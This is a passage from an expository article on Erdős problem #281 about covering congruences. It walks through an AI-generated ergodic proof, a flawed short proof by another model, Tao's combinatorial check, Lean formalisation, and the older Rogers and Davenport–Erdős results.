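The shifted classes have the same moduli as the original ones, but with each new modulus, the member closest to 0 is about twice as far away. These classes don't cover 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 9, and they leave more than half of all integers uncovered. This is another choice of classes for which these moduli fail the hypothesis. If a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis, no such choice exists, so $C(a)$ can't have positive measure.

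The proof uses the hypothesis only in Step 4, where it applies it to $b$, not $a$. Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that a suitable $x$ exists but doesn't identify it, so the required $b$ isn't known in advance and the hypothesis has to hold for every choice. Knowing it for $a$ and all shifts of $a$ by ordinary integers would not be enough, because such a shift slides the uncovered set along the number line without changing its density.

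### Step 5: one cut-off for every choice

So far, the proof has shown that $d(U_k(a))$ tends to 0 for each choice $a$. But the cut-off $k$ for a given tolerance may depend on $a$. There are infinitely many choices, so there may be no largest cut-off to use for all of them.

This difficulty doesn't arise when no two moduli share a factor, as with the primes, because the density is then the same for every choice of classes. In terms of step 4, any choice is a shift of any other by some profinite integer, and shifting doesn't change the measure of $C_k(a)$.

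For the general case, the proof uses Dini's theorem. By this theorem, if a sequence of continuous functions on a compact space never increases at any point and tends to 0 at every point, then it tends to 0 uniformly. This means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some function in the sequence is below $\varepsilon$ at all points.

Compactness is essential here. On the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, the powers $t, t^2, t^3, \dots$ decrease to 0 for each fixed $t$. But for every $k$, numbers close enough to 1 have a $k$-th power above 1/2, so no single power is below 1/2 on the whole interval. The interval is not compact because its endpoint 1 is missing. Adding 1 makes it compact, but then the powers no longer tend to 0 everywhere, because every power of 1 is 1.

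In #281, the points of the space are the choices $a$, and the functions are $f_k(a)=d(U_k(a))$. Two choices are close if they agree on a long initial stretch of the list. The functions satisfy the conditions of Dini's theorem:

- Each $f_k$ is continuous, because it depends only on the first $k$ classes. Two choices that agree that far have exactly the same value of $f_k$.
- For each choice, $f_k(a)$ never increases with $k$, since further classes can only remove integers.
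- Steps 1 to 4 show that $f_k(a)$ tends to 0 for every $a$.
- The space of choices is compact, because each modulus offers only finitely many classes.

Dini's theorem then gives a $k$ for which $d(U_k(a))<\varepsilon$ for every choice $a$, which is the conclusion of #281.

Suppose that no single $k$ worked for $\varepsilon = 1/10$. Then for every $k$ there would be a bad choice $a^{(k)}$ that leaves at least a tenth of the integers uncovered after $k$ classes. Each modulus has only finitely many classes, so infinitely many of the bad choices use the same class for the first modulus. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the second modulus, then on the third, and so on. These shared classes form one infinite choice $a$.

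For any $j$, some bad choice $a^{(k)}$ with $k \ge j$ agrees with $a$ on the first $j$ moduli. Therefore

$$f_j(a)=f_j(a^{(k)})\ge f_k(a^{(k)})\ge \tfrac1{10}.$$

So $a$ would leave at least a tenth of the integers uncovered at every finite stage, and steps 1 to 4 have already ruled this out. Without those steps the argument would fail here, as it does in a faulty short proof by another model, because a choice that leaves a tenth at every finite stage may still leave nothing at the end. (Compactness of the profinite integers follows from the same kind of repeated selection. It is also what guarantees that they have a Haar measure of total size 1.)

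The proof shows that $k$ exists but gives no formula for how large it must be. For a particular list, one could in principle find $k$ by computing the worst-case uncovered density $\delta_k$ for $k=1$, then $k=2$, and so on. If the list satisfies the theorem's hypothesis, this search is guaranteed to end, but it could take impractically long.

### The link to Furstenberg's correspondence principle

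Mathematicians have long used ergodic theory to study sets of integers. In *Ergodic Ramsey Theory*, Moreira (2021) describes Furstenberg's correspondence principle as the main interface between dynamics and combinatorics. Hillel Furstenberg introduced the principle to give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem. By that theorem, every set of integers with positive upper density contains arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29) of any finite length.

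The principle translates a question about a set of integers into one about a moving system. It represents the set as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 at each position that belongs to the set. Shifting the string one place then corresponds to adding 1. In *Ergodic Transference Theorem*, Tao sets out the principle in the space of all such strings. Averages over longer and longer stretches of the string lead to a measure on this space that doesn't change under the shift. If the original set has positive upper density, the corresponding set in this space has positive measure. A progression among the integers becomes a point that returns to this set at equally spaced times. According to *Szemerédi's Theorem via Ergodic Theory*, the ergodic approach is still the only known way to prove some generalisations of Szemerédi's theorem.

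According to Okonkwo, Tao saw GPT-5.2 Pro's argument as a variant of the correspondence principle that relies more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than usual. Furstenberg started with a dense set of integers and built a system from it, whereas the ergodic proof starts with a set of positive measure, $C(a)$, and obtains from it a dense set of integers that the shifted choice leaves uncovered. The proof doesn't have to construct a special system because #281 is entirely about remainders, and all the congruence conditions already make sense on the profinite completion.

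The proof relies more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem because the list of moduli is infinite. Finding a progression of, say, five terms only requires checking five positions in the string, and conditions on finitely many positions carry over easily from long averages to the limiting measure and back. Membership of $C(a)$, however, depends on infinitely many congruences. The proof needs a single starting point $x$ from which the sequence satisfies all of them for a positive share of the time, and Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that one exists.

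Tao thought that a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory could have solved #281, though working out how to transfer the problem into that setting would have taken some thought. He doubted that Erdős and Graham would have tried Birkhoff's theorem on a problem like this. Covering congruences looked like the relevant subject, and they knew it well, so the problem may have seemed harder to them than it was.

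## Checking the proof

A wrong proof of #281 can look a lot like the right one. Soon after Somani's announcement, a forum user gave the same question to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced a wrong proof in much less than 41 minutes. The error is in one sentence near the end. The proof was a few paragraphs long and used no ergodic theory, and a reader who didn't know the subject found it easier to follow than GPT-5.2 Pro's.

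### A short proof that fails

DeepSeek's answer supposes that for some $\varepsilon > 0$ no cut-off $k$ works. It then uses compactness, much as step 5 of the ergodic proof does, to find one infinite choice $a$ that leaves density at least $\varepsilon$ uncovered at every finite stage. So far the argument is correct. The answer then asserts that, because the sets $U_k(a)$ are periodic and shrinking, the integers common to all of them have density

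$$d(U_\infty(a))=\lim_{k\to\infty} d(U_k(a))\ge\varepsilon,$$

which would contradict the hypothesis.

This equation can fail, as the earlier example with the powers of 2 from 4 onward showed. The same construction with the powers of 3 lets us follow the numbers. List the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, call them $m_1, m_2, m_3, \dots$, and remove the class $m_i$ mod $3^i$ for each $i$:

| Stage | Class removed | Share left | Survivors closest to 0 |
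|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mod 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1 and −1 |
| 2 | 1 mod 9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 mod 27 | 14/27 ≈ 0.519 | 2 and −2 |
| 4 | 2 mod 81 | 41/81 ≈ 0.506 | −2 |
| 5 | −2 mod 243 | 122/243 ≈ 0.502 | 4 and −4 |

The share of integers left levels off at about 0.502, but each integer $m_i$ has been removed by stage $i$, so no integer survives all the stages. As the stages go on, the remaining integers are further and further from 0.

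DeepSeek's mistake was to swap two limits. For this choice of classes,

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{\#\big(U_k(a)\cap[1,N]\big)}{N}\approx 0.502,\qquad \lim_{N\to\infty}\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{\#\big(U_k(a)\cap[1,N]\big)}{N}=0.$$

The first expression concerns all the integers after finitely many classes are removed, while the second concerns the integers up to $N$ after all the classes are removed, which leaves none.

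Another forum user gave a counterexample that keeps only the integers whose remainder modulo $6^n$ is at least $2^n$ for every $n$. The condition for each $n$ removes a share $2^n/6^n = 1/3^n$ of the integers, so again at least half remain at every finite stage. But every positive integer is removed once $2^n$ exceeds it. Unlike the example with powers of 3, which removes one class per modulus as #281 does, this one removes many classes for each modulus.

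These examples refute DeepSeek's step but don't contradict the theorem, because they fail its hypothesis. The powers of 3 fail it, like the powers of 2, because the choice 0 mod 3, 0 mod 9, 0 mod 27, … leaves two thirds of the integers uncovered. DeepSeek's argument applies the hypothesis only to the choice $a$ it has just constructed, which is not enough to justify the step.

### How the shift avoids the trap

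Part of DeepSeek's equation is true. Since $U_\infty(a)$ lies inside every $U_k(a)$, its upper density is at most the limit of the densities of the $U_k(a)$. That limit is the Haar measure of $C(a)$, the set of profinite integers that avoid all the classes. *Procounting measures and the Bateman–Horn conjecture* (2026) gives a similar one-way bound for sets of primes, whose density among the primes is at most the measure of their closure. It also notes that a set can have positive measure and empty interior. $C(a)$ is such a set in the example with powers of 3. Its measure is about 0.502, but it contains no whole congruence class, because every class contains ordinary integers and $C(a)$ contains none.

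The claim in the ergodic proof is that $U_\infty(b)$ has positive density for some shifted choice $b$, not that $U_\infty(a)$ does. For the powers of 3, a shift by "one half" works. Let $x$ be a profinite integer for which $2x$ leaves remainder 1 modulo every power of 3, so $x$ leaves remainders 2, 5, 14, 41 and 122 modulo 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243. Subtracting $x$ turns the five classes in the table into 1 mod 3, 5 mod 9, 12 mod 27, 42 mod 81 and 119 mod 243. Their members closest to 0 are 1, −4, 12, −39 and 119, each roughly half the modulus away.

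Up to $N$, the shifted class modulo $3^i$ removes at most $N/3^i + 1$ integers, and none once $3^i$ is well above $2N$. So the classes after stage $j$ remove at most $N(1/3^{j+1} + 1/3^{j+2} + \cdots)$ integers, plus one for each of the roughly $\log N$ classes that contain an integer up to $N$. For large $j$ and $N$ this is a negligible share of the integers up to $N$, so all the shifted classes together still leave a set of density about 0.502 uncovered.

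In the original choice, the class modulo $3^i$ contained $m_i$, which is close to 0 however large the modulus is. Each class therefore removed at least one small integer, and together the infinitely many classes removed every integer. The shift moves these members far from 0.

### Models as checkers

The forum user who tried DeepSeek gave both proofs to Opus, a model from Anthropic, which classified them as equivalent. This was wrong, because only one of the proofs is valid. They have similar outlines, and both use compactness to combine many bad choices into one, so a checker that compares only the outlines could miss the false equation.

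Another user posted a transcript of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, working on the same question. In the transcript, titled *Residue Class Density Problem*, the model soon brings up the profinite integers and notes that density and Haar measure agree for "well-behaved" sets. It then restates the hypothesis of #281 as if it meant that the uncovered profinite integers have measure 0. Steps 1 to 4 of the ergodic proof have to establish this, so a proof built on the restatement would assume the hardest part.

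Okonkwo reports that Gemini 3 Pro judged GPT-5.2 Pro's proof correct, and that a researcher who repeatedly asked GPT-5.2 Pro to check it got only one complaint, about a gap in the second step. These verdicts are some evidence that the proof is correct, but it's hard to say how much without knowing how often the same models reject wrong proofs of similar length. Opus's mistake is one reason not to rely on them.

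### Tao's combinatorial version

Tao was more impressed by the proof's lack of errors than by its method. He said the main dangers in this problem were interchanging limits and getting quantifiers (phrases such as "for every choice" and "there is a $k$") in the wrong order, and he thought earlier language models would almost certainly have made such mistakes. DeepSeek's answer interchanges limits incorrectly. One bad answer is little evidence of how often DeepSeek's model would fail, but it shows that a language model can make this mistake on this problem.

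According to Okonkwo, Tao checked the proof by translating it by hand into combinatorial language. He replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality and reworked the derivation, and the proof held up. This is a stronger check than reading line by line, because a reader can miss that one of a famous theorem's conditions fails.

The inequality concerns averages over runs of consecutive integers of any length. Suppose $E$ is a periodic set of integers with density $\eta$. Call an integer $x$ bad if, for some $N$, more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the integers $x+1, \dots, x+N$ lie in $E$. Then the bad integers have density at most $\eta/\lambda$. Tao's *Lecture Notes 3 for 247A* cover the Euclidean version, which uses averages over balls instead of runs of integers.

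For a fixed $N$, the average share over all $x$ is $\eta$, so the share exceeds $\lambda$ for at most a fraction $\eta/\lambda$ of them. The maximal inequality gives the same bound even when each $x$ has its own $N$. An integer is bad if more than a share $\lambda$ of its stretch lies in $E$. We move along the number line from left to right, mark off the stretch of the first bad integer, jump to the end of that stretch, and continue to the next bad integer. The marked stretches do not overlap, and their total length is at least the number of bad integers. More than a share $\lambda$ of each lies in $E$, so there are at most $1/\lambda$ times as many bad integers as members of $E$.

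One way to prove #281 with this inequality starts by assuming that the conclusion fails. By compactness, some choice $a$ then leaves density at least $\delta > 0$ at every finite stage.

1. Choose a stage $j$ late enough that all the later classes together lower the uncovered density by less than $\delta/8$. This is possible because the densities decrease to a limit.
2. For any $k > j$, let $E$ be the set of integers that survive stage $j$ but not stage $k$. Its density is less than $\delta/8$. Taking $\lambda = \delta/2$, the bad integers have density at most 1/4, so some integer $x_k$ is not bad.
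3. Let $L$ be the least common multiple of the first $j$ moduli. The set $U_j(a)$ repeats every $L$ integers, so it fills at least a share $\delta$ of any stretch whose length is a multiple of $L$. In stretches that start just after $x_k$, at most a share $\delta/2$ lies in $E$. So at least $\delta/2$ lies in $U_k(a)$.
4. Shift the classes by $x_k$. The shifted choice leaves at least $\delta/2$ of the integers from 1 to $N$ uncovered after $k$ classes, for every multiple $N$ of $L$.
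5. Do this for every $k > j$, and combine the shifted choices into one infinite choice $b$ by the repeated selection in step 5 of the ergodic proof. At every finite stage, $b$ leaves at least $\delta/2$ of the integers from 1 to $N$, for every multiple $N$ of $L$.

There are only finitely many integers from 1 to $N$, so the set of survivors among them eventually stops changing as we add more classes. Therefore at least a fraction $\delta/2$ of the integers from 1 to $N$ survive all the classes of $b$. This holds for arbitrarily large $N$, so $U_\infty(b)$ does not have density 0, which contradicts the hypothesis.

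Swapping the limits is valid because $L$ and the bound $\delta/2$ do not depend on $k$. At every stage, the integers up to $N$ have at least half the density they should have, whereas in the example with powers of 3 they disappear. The shifts $x_k$ are all ordinary integers, and the profinite shift from the ergodic proof appears only as something they approach.

Replacing Birkhoff's theorem with a maximal inequality is natural, because the theorem follows from such an inequality. Birkhoff's original proof took 50 pages. In 1939, Kakutani and Yosida formulated a maximal ergodic theorem, with a ten-page proof, that implies Birkhoff's.

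### The dispute over Fatou's lemma

The repeated runs of GPT-5.2 Pro also produced a possible way around the gap they had flagged, using Fatou's lemma. Tao objected that this used the lemma in the wrong direction, an error he knew well because he had just taught graduate measure theory. Okonkwo reports that a later check found the argument valid because it applied the lemma to the complement of the set, which reverses the direction.

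Fatou's lemma concerns a sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that are never negative. It compares the integral of their lower limit with the lower limit of their integrals:

$$\int \liminf_{N\to\infty} f_N\,d\mu\ \le\ \liminf_{N\to\infty}\int f_N\,d\mu.$$

The lower limit (lim inf) of a sequence is the smallest value that it keeps returning to or approaching, and the upper limit (lim sup) is the largest. Suppose, for example, that on an interval of length 1, $f_N$ is 1 on the left half and 0 on the right half when $N$ is odd, and these values swap when $N$ is even. Every $f_N$ has integral 1/2. But at each point the values alternate between 0 and 1, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 everywhere.

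In #281, fix a choice $a$ and write $C$ for $C(a)$. Let $f_N(x)$ be the share of the profinite integers $x+1, \dots, x+N$ that lie in $C$. Shifting a set doesn't change its Haar measure, so

$$\int f_N\,d\mu=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mu(C-n)=\mu(C)$$

for every $N$, where $C-n$ is the set of $x$ for which $x+n$ lies in $C$. Applying Fatou's lemma directly gives

$$\int\liminf_{N\to\infty} f_N\,d\mu\le\mu(C).$$

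This bounds the visits to $C$ from above. The bound would hold even if the sequence from every starting point spent a negligible share of its time in $C$, so it doesn't help. The lecture notes *Ergodic theory* use the lemma in this direction on the same kind of averages, but there they need an upper bound, to show that the limiting average of a function is no larger overall than the function itself.

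The proof of #281 needs a lower bound. Instead of counting visits to $C$, we can count visits to its complement, which make up the share $1-f_N(x)$. This is never negative and its integral is $1-\mu(C)$, so Fatou's lemma gives

$$\int\liminf_{N\to\infty}(1-f_N)\,d\mu\le 1-\mu(C).$$

The lower limit of $1-f_N$ is 1 minus the upper limit of $f_N$. Since the whole group has measure 1, this rearranges to

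$$\int\limsup_{N\to\infty} f_N\,d\mu\ge\mu(C).$$

A function whose average is at least $\mu(C)$ must be at least $\mu(C)$ somewhere. So there is an $x$ whose orbit visits $C$ at a set of times with upper density at least $\mu(C)$. As in step 4 of the ergodic proof, these times are the integers that a shifted choice leaves uncovered, so $\mu(C)=0$ by the hypothesis. Step 5 then completes the proof.

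This version uses neither Birkhoff's theorem nor the ergodicity of adding 1. Its intermediate result is slightly weaker, since Birkhoff's theorem gives a shifted set whose density exists and equals $\mu(C)$, while Fatou's lemma gives only a shifted set whose upper density is at least $\mu(C)$, which is enough for #281.

Taking the complement works only because $f_N$ is never above 1. Without some common upper bound, the conclusion can fail. For instance, if $f_N$ is $N$ strictly between 0 and $1/N$ and 0 elsewhere, every integral is 1, but at each point the values are eventually 0.

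Okonkwo treats the episode as a near miss for the proof. That seems too strong, because the dispute was about a proposed shortcut that the version with Birkhoff's theorem doesn't need. But it does show how easy it is to get the direction of such an inequality wrong, and how an argument's validity can depend on a short remark about the complement.

### The Lean version

Aristotle and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model from Google, later produced a Lean version of the proof. A Lean proof starts from a formal statement of the theorem. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, verifies that every step follows from Lean's rules and results already proved. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library.

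*Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) used both tools to verify a multiplication method, and it describes Aristotle's usual task. The user supplies Lean code with some lemmas stated but not proved, and Aristotle tries to prove them without changing anything else. The kernel checks the output, so nobody has to trust Aristotle's reasoning. DeepSeek's argument would fail at this point because its false equation has no valid proof.

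Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project even when the original is short. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. Yet according to a package on Reservoir (2026), a registry of Lean projects, Claude, Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex formalised a unit-distance proof in one working day that June. The ergodic proof of #281 uses standard tools, and the version with Fatou's lemma uses even fewer.

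Aristotle does not always finish a proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a test on two papers about Erdős problems. On one paper, Aristotle ran for 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps. On the other, about problem #1196, it ran for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file with no proof of the only theorem. Lean lets a user mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", so a file can compile without proving what it states. A newer system filled all the gaps, using 8,513 lines for the first paper and 3,988 for the second.

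A complete Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't show that the text it was translated from is correct. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem #728 had minor errors, which Aristotle repaired during the translation. For #281, Tao's check is therefore better evidence about GPT-5.2 Pro's own text, though the Lean version is better evidence that the theorem is true.

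### What a person still has to check

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what Erdős and Graham meant. According to the Lean reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. When Aristotle proved a version of problem #124 in November 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. His comment is in the chat thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. For problem #367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the proof but wrote the final statement by hand as a safeguard, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

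For #281, the statement is short, but there are several ways to get it wrong:

- If the formal conclusion lets $k$ depend on the choice of classes, the theorem is weaker and a proof can leave out step 5 altogether.
- If the hypothesis says that the uncovered profinite integers have measure 0, as in Kimi's restatement, the theorem assumes what steps 1 to 4 should prove.
- If a "choice" may skip moduli, the hypothesis has to hold even when one removes nothing. No list of moduli satisfies it, so the theorem is true for a trivial reason.

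Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these statements. A mistake that makes the statement false is less dangerous, because a false statement can't be proved. For instance, if the hypothesis required density 0 for only some choice of classes, the powers of 3 would be a counterexample. Proving in Lean that the primes satisfy the formal hypothesis would rule out the version with skipped moduli.

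The other thing to look for is added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean manual warns that false or inconsistent axioms undermine everything that depends on them. For example, someone could add Birkhoff's theorem as an axiom to avoid formalising it. If they wrote "every $x$" instead of "almost every $x$", the axiom would be false. In the example with powers of 3, it would imply that about half the terms of the sequence 1, 2, 3, … are in $C(a)$, when in fact none are. One could then prove anything from that contradiction, including the negation of #281.

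Lean records the axioms behind each proof, so this check takes little time. Lean provides three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. The Lean manual recommends a stricter procedure only for high-risk uses, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI, where the proof's author may be trying to cheat. A person writes the statement separately in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator checks the submitted proof against it. Writing the statement separately is also a sensible precaution against honest mistakes.

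## The earlier solution found in the literature

Neither Tao's check nor Lean could rule out that #281 had already been solved. Somani had found no prior solution, and AI tools for searching the literature turned up nothing on the question with infinitely many moduli. Then a commenter called KoishiChan, writing in the problem's thread on erdosproblems.com, pointed to chapter V of *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. Two theorems in that chapter together answer the question. Tao followed the references and found that one theorem goes back to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself. The other is a result of C. A. Rogers, who never published it separately.

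Erdős had published half of a solution in 1936, 44 years before he posed the problem, though some people who read the news concluded that he had solved it completely. The 1936 theorem deals only with multiples, meaning the classes 0 mod $n_i$, whereas #281 is about every choice of classes. Rogers' theorem connects the two.

### Rogers' theorem

Take a finite list of moduli and keep it fixed while the classes vary. By Rogers' theorem, the uncovered set has its largest density when every class is 0 mod $n_i$. Writing $U_k(0)$ for the integers that none of the first $k$ moduli divides, this means

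$$d(U_k(a))\le d(U_k(0))\quad\text{for every choice } a.$$

*An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings* (Kucheriaviy, 2026) states Rogers' theorem in terms of the covered integers, whose density is smallest when every congruence class contains 0.

With the moduli 4 and 6, the pattern of covered integers repeats every 12, so it is enough to count from 0 to 11. The classes 0 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 cover 0, 4, 6 and 8, and leave 8 of the 12, a density of 2/3. The classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 cover 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8, and leave a density of only 7/12. The first pair covers less because its classes overlap at 0, 12, 24 and so on, while the second pair is disjoint, since one class contains only even numbers and the other only odd ones. Classes that all contain 0 overlap as much as they can, which reduces how many integers they cover.

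The four moduli 2, 3, 4 and 6 show a bigger effect. The classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 leave a density of 1/12, as we saw earlier, and no choice leaves less. If all four classes are 0, the moduli 4 and 6 contribute nothing, since their multiples are already even, and the uncovered density is 1/3. A random choice leaves 5/24 on average, because each integer avoids a random class modulo $n$ with probability $1-1/n$, and

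$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac5{24}.$$

The average uncovered density can be close to 0 while the maximum is close to 1. *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (Filaseta, Ford and colleagues, 2006) considers all the moduli from just above $N$ up to $N^{1+\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The average uncovered density is then about $N^{-\eta}$, which tends to 0 as $N$ grows. But Erdős proved in the 1930s that if every class is 0, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is an $\eta>0$ for which the uncovered density is at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $N$ is large.

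Some web summaries get the theorem wrong. According to *rogers theorem on sieving*, the remaining density is "maximised when all moduli are pairwise coprime", meaning that no two share a factor. But the moduli are fixed in Rogers' theorem, and when they are coprime, every choice of classes leaves the same density, so the theorem is trivial. The summary is also nearly backwards, because the maximum is always at least the average, $\prod(1-1/n_i)$, and equals it when the moduli are coprime.

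### Proving it one prime at a time

The proof is short for two moduli. Two classes either don't meet or meet in a single class modulo the least common multiple, so their overlap is never larger than when both classes are 0.

With three or more moduli, counting overlaps in pairs isn't enough. Adding the sizes of three classes and subtracting the overlap of each pair removes the integers in all three classes once too often, so one has to add them back. More overlap can then increase both the amount subtracted and the amount added back. The proof avoids this problem by changing the classes gradually and checking at each stage that the covered set doesn't grow.

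Let $L$ be the least common multiple of the moduli. Whether an integer is covered depends only on its remainder modulo $L$, so we only need to count the covered remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, choosing a remainder modulo $L$ is the same as independently choosing a remainder modulo each prime power in the factorisation of $L$. Each congruence class splits in the same way. For example, an integer is 1 mod 6 exactly when it is 1 mod 2 and 1 mod 3.

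Now we pick a prime $p$ and set the condition at $p$ to 0 in every class, without changing the conditions at the other primes. This can't enlarge the covered set. To see why, we sort the remainders modulo $L$ into groups that agree at every prime except $p$. Within one group, some classes cover nothing because their conditions at other primes fail. Each of the rest covers a class modulo some power of $p$, which is the whole group if that power is $p^0=1$. Let $p^f$ be the smallest of these powers.

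- Before the change, the class with modulus $p^f$ covers a share $1/p^f$ of the group by itself, and the other classes may cover more.
- After the change, the classes are 0 mod $p^f$ and 0 modulo higher powers of $p$. The first contains all the others, so together they cover exactly $1/p^f$.

The count in each group therefore stays the same or falls, and so does the total. Doing this for each prime in turn makes every class 0 mod $n_i$, which proves the theorem. Here is the procedure for the classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6, with the covered remainders modulo 12 grouped by their remainder modulo 3:

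| Stage | Classes | 0 mod 3 | 1 mod 3 | 2 mod 3 | Total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 mod 4, 1 mod 6 | 0 | 1, 4, 7 | 8 | 5 |
| After the prime 2 | 0 mod 4, 4 mod 6 | 0 | 4, 10 | 8 | 4 |
| After the prime 3 | 0 mod 4, 0 mod 6 | 0, 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The first change makes the second class even. In the middle group, 4 and 10 replace the odd numbers 1 and 7, and 4 was already covered. The second change moves a covered remainder from one group to another without changing the total.

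Combinatorialists call this kind of step a compression. It depends on the multiples of $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and so on being nested. Kucheriaviy gives a family of examples without this nesting. The smallest has four elements, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are added digit by digit modulo 2. The sets {00, 10}, {00, 01} and {00, 11} all contain 00 and together cover all four pairs. Adding 10 to the second set turns it into {10, 11}, and the three sets then miss 01. The sets therefore cover more when they all contain 00, the opposite of what Rogers' theorem would require. The compression step fails here because none of the three sets contains another.

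Finding the size of the union at each prime separately and multiplying the results gives the wrong answer. Modulo 6, for example, there are four multiples of 2 or 3 (0, 2, 3 and 4), but multiplying would give $2\times3=6$. Kucheriaviy's proof of his first lemma contains this mistake, but the lemma is true and can be proved by changing one coordinate at a time. His main result extends Rogers' theorem to finite commutative rings, which are finite systems with addition and multiplication. The theorem holds in such a ring exactly when the ring is a product of smaller rings, each of which has nested ideals (the counterparts of "all multiples of $n$").

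### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

Rogers' theorem is about finite lists, and the other half of the solution is about the passage from finite lists to infinite ones. For an infinite list of moduli, let $M_k$ be the set of positive integers that at least one of the first $k$ moduli divides, and let $M$ be the set that at least one of all the moduli divides. The densities of $M_1, M_2, \dots$ increase to some limit $t$. Davenport and Erdős proved that

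$$\text{the lower density of } M = t = \lim_{k\to\infty} d(M_k).$$

For the uncovered set, this means that the upper density of $U_\infty(0)$ is the limit of the densities of $U_k(0)$.

Half of this is immediate. Since $M$ contains every $M_k$, its lower density is at least $d(M_k)$ for each $k$, and so at least $t$. The harder half is showing that the infinitely many moduli together don't raise the lower density above $t$.

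This needs proof because $M$ may have no density, as Besicovitch discovered. One can build an example like his from Erdős's result about moduli between $N$ and $N^{1+\eta}$. The example uses a sequence of blocks of moduli of this form, each much further out than the last. The multiples of the first block have density at most 1/20, those of the second at most 1/40, those of the third at most 1/80, and so on. The multiples of any finite number of blocks therefore have total density at most 1/10, so $t$ is at most 1/10.

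Just before a new block starts, only the earlier blocks matter, and the share of the integers from 1 to $N$ that lie in $M$ is about 1/10 or less. But every integer in the new block is a multiple of itself, so it lies in $M$. By the end of a block that runs from $N$ to $N^{1+\eta}$, at least about $1-N^{-\eta}$ of the integers so far are in $M$, which is nearly all of them if $N$ is large. The share then falls back before the next block, and the cycle repeats forever. So $M$ has upper density 1, even though the density of $M_k$ never exceeds 1/10. The theorem guarantees that the share always comes back down to $t$, but it does not limit how high the share can rise in between.

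The theorem also fails for other choices of classes. In the earlier example with powers of 3, more than half of the integers remain uncovered at every finite stage, but all the classes together cover every integer. This is possible because even the largest moduli in that example have classes that contain small integers. If the class is 0, a large modulus $n$ can't cover any small positive integers, because the positive multiples of $n$ start at $n$.

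### A proof with random integers

One way to prove the harder half is to choose a random positive integer $n$ with probability proportional to $1/n^s$, for a fixed $s>1$. If $s=1$, the probabilities can't add up to 1 because the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ is infinite, but any larger $s$ works. Let $P_s(A)$ be the probability that $n$ lies in $A$. The probability that $n$ is a multiple of $m$ is exactly $1/m^s$, which approaches $1/m$, the density of the multiples of $m$, as $s$ falls to 1.

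For a finite list, $P_s(M_k)$ likewise tends to $d(M_k)$. If the moduli are 4 and 6, the probability that at least one of them divides the random integer is

$$\frac1{4^s}+\frac1{6^s}-\frac1{12^s}.$$

This is about 0.08 for $s=2$ and 0.29 for $s=1.1$, and it tends to 1/3, the density of the covered set.

The values in this example rise as $s$ falls, and the same is true for every list. The random integer is divisible by $p^j$ with probability $1/p^{js}$, and its exponents at different primes are independent. One can therefore build it by drawing each exponent separately. Lowering $s$ makes larger exponents more likely. If one uses the same random draws for both values of $s$, the integer for the smaller $s$ has exponents at least as large at every prime, so it is a multiple of the other integer. Any multiple of a member of $M_k$ is also in $M_k$, so lowering $s$ can only raise the probability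 of landing in $M_k$. It follows that

$$P_s(M_k)\le d(M_k)\le t\quad\text{for every } s>1 \text{ and every } k.$$

Unlike density, $P_s$ adds up over infinitely many disjoint sets, so for fixed $s$ the value $P_s(M_k)$ tends to $P_s(M)$ as $k$ grows. Hence $P_s(M)\le t$ for every $s>1$.

The last step is to return to ordinary density. Let $\zeta(s)$ be the sum of $1/n^s$ over all positive integers $n$. Rearranging the sum that defines $P_s(M)$ gives

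$$P_s(M)=\sum_{N=1}^{\infty} w_N(s)\,\frac{\#(M\cap[1,N])}{N},\qquad w_N(s)=\frac{N}{\zeta(s)}\left(\frac1{N^s}-\frac1{(N+1)^s}\right).$$

The weights $w_N(s)$ are positive and add up to 1, so $P_s(M)$ is a weighted average of the shares of $M$ among the integers from 1 to $N$. As $s$ falls to 1, $\zeta(s)$ grows without limit and the weight on any particular $N$ tends to 0, so the average depends more and more on large values of $N$. If the lower density of $M$ were greater than $t$, the share would stay above $t$ by some fixed margin for all large $N$, and the average would also be above $t$ for $s$ close enough to 1. But $P_s(M)\le t$, so the lower density is exactly $t$.

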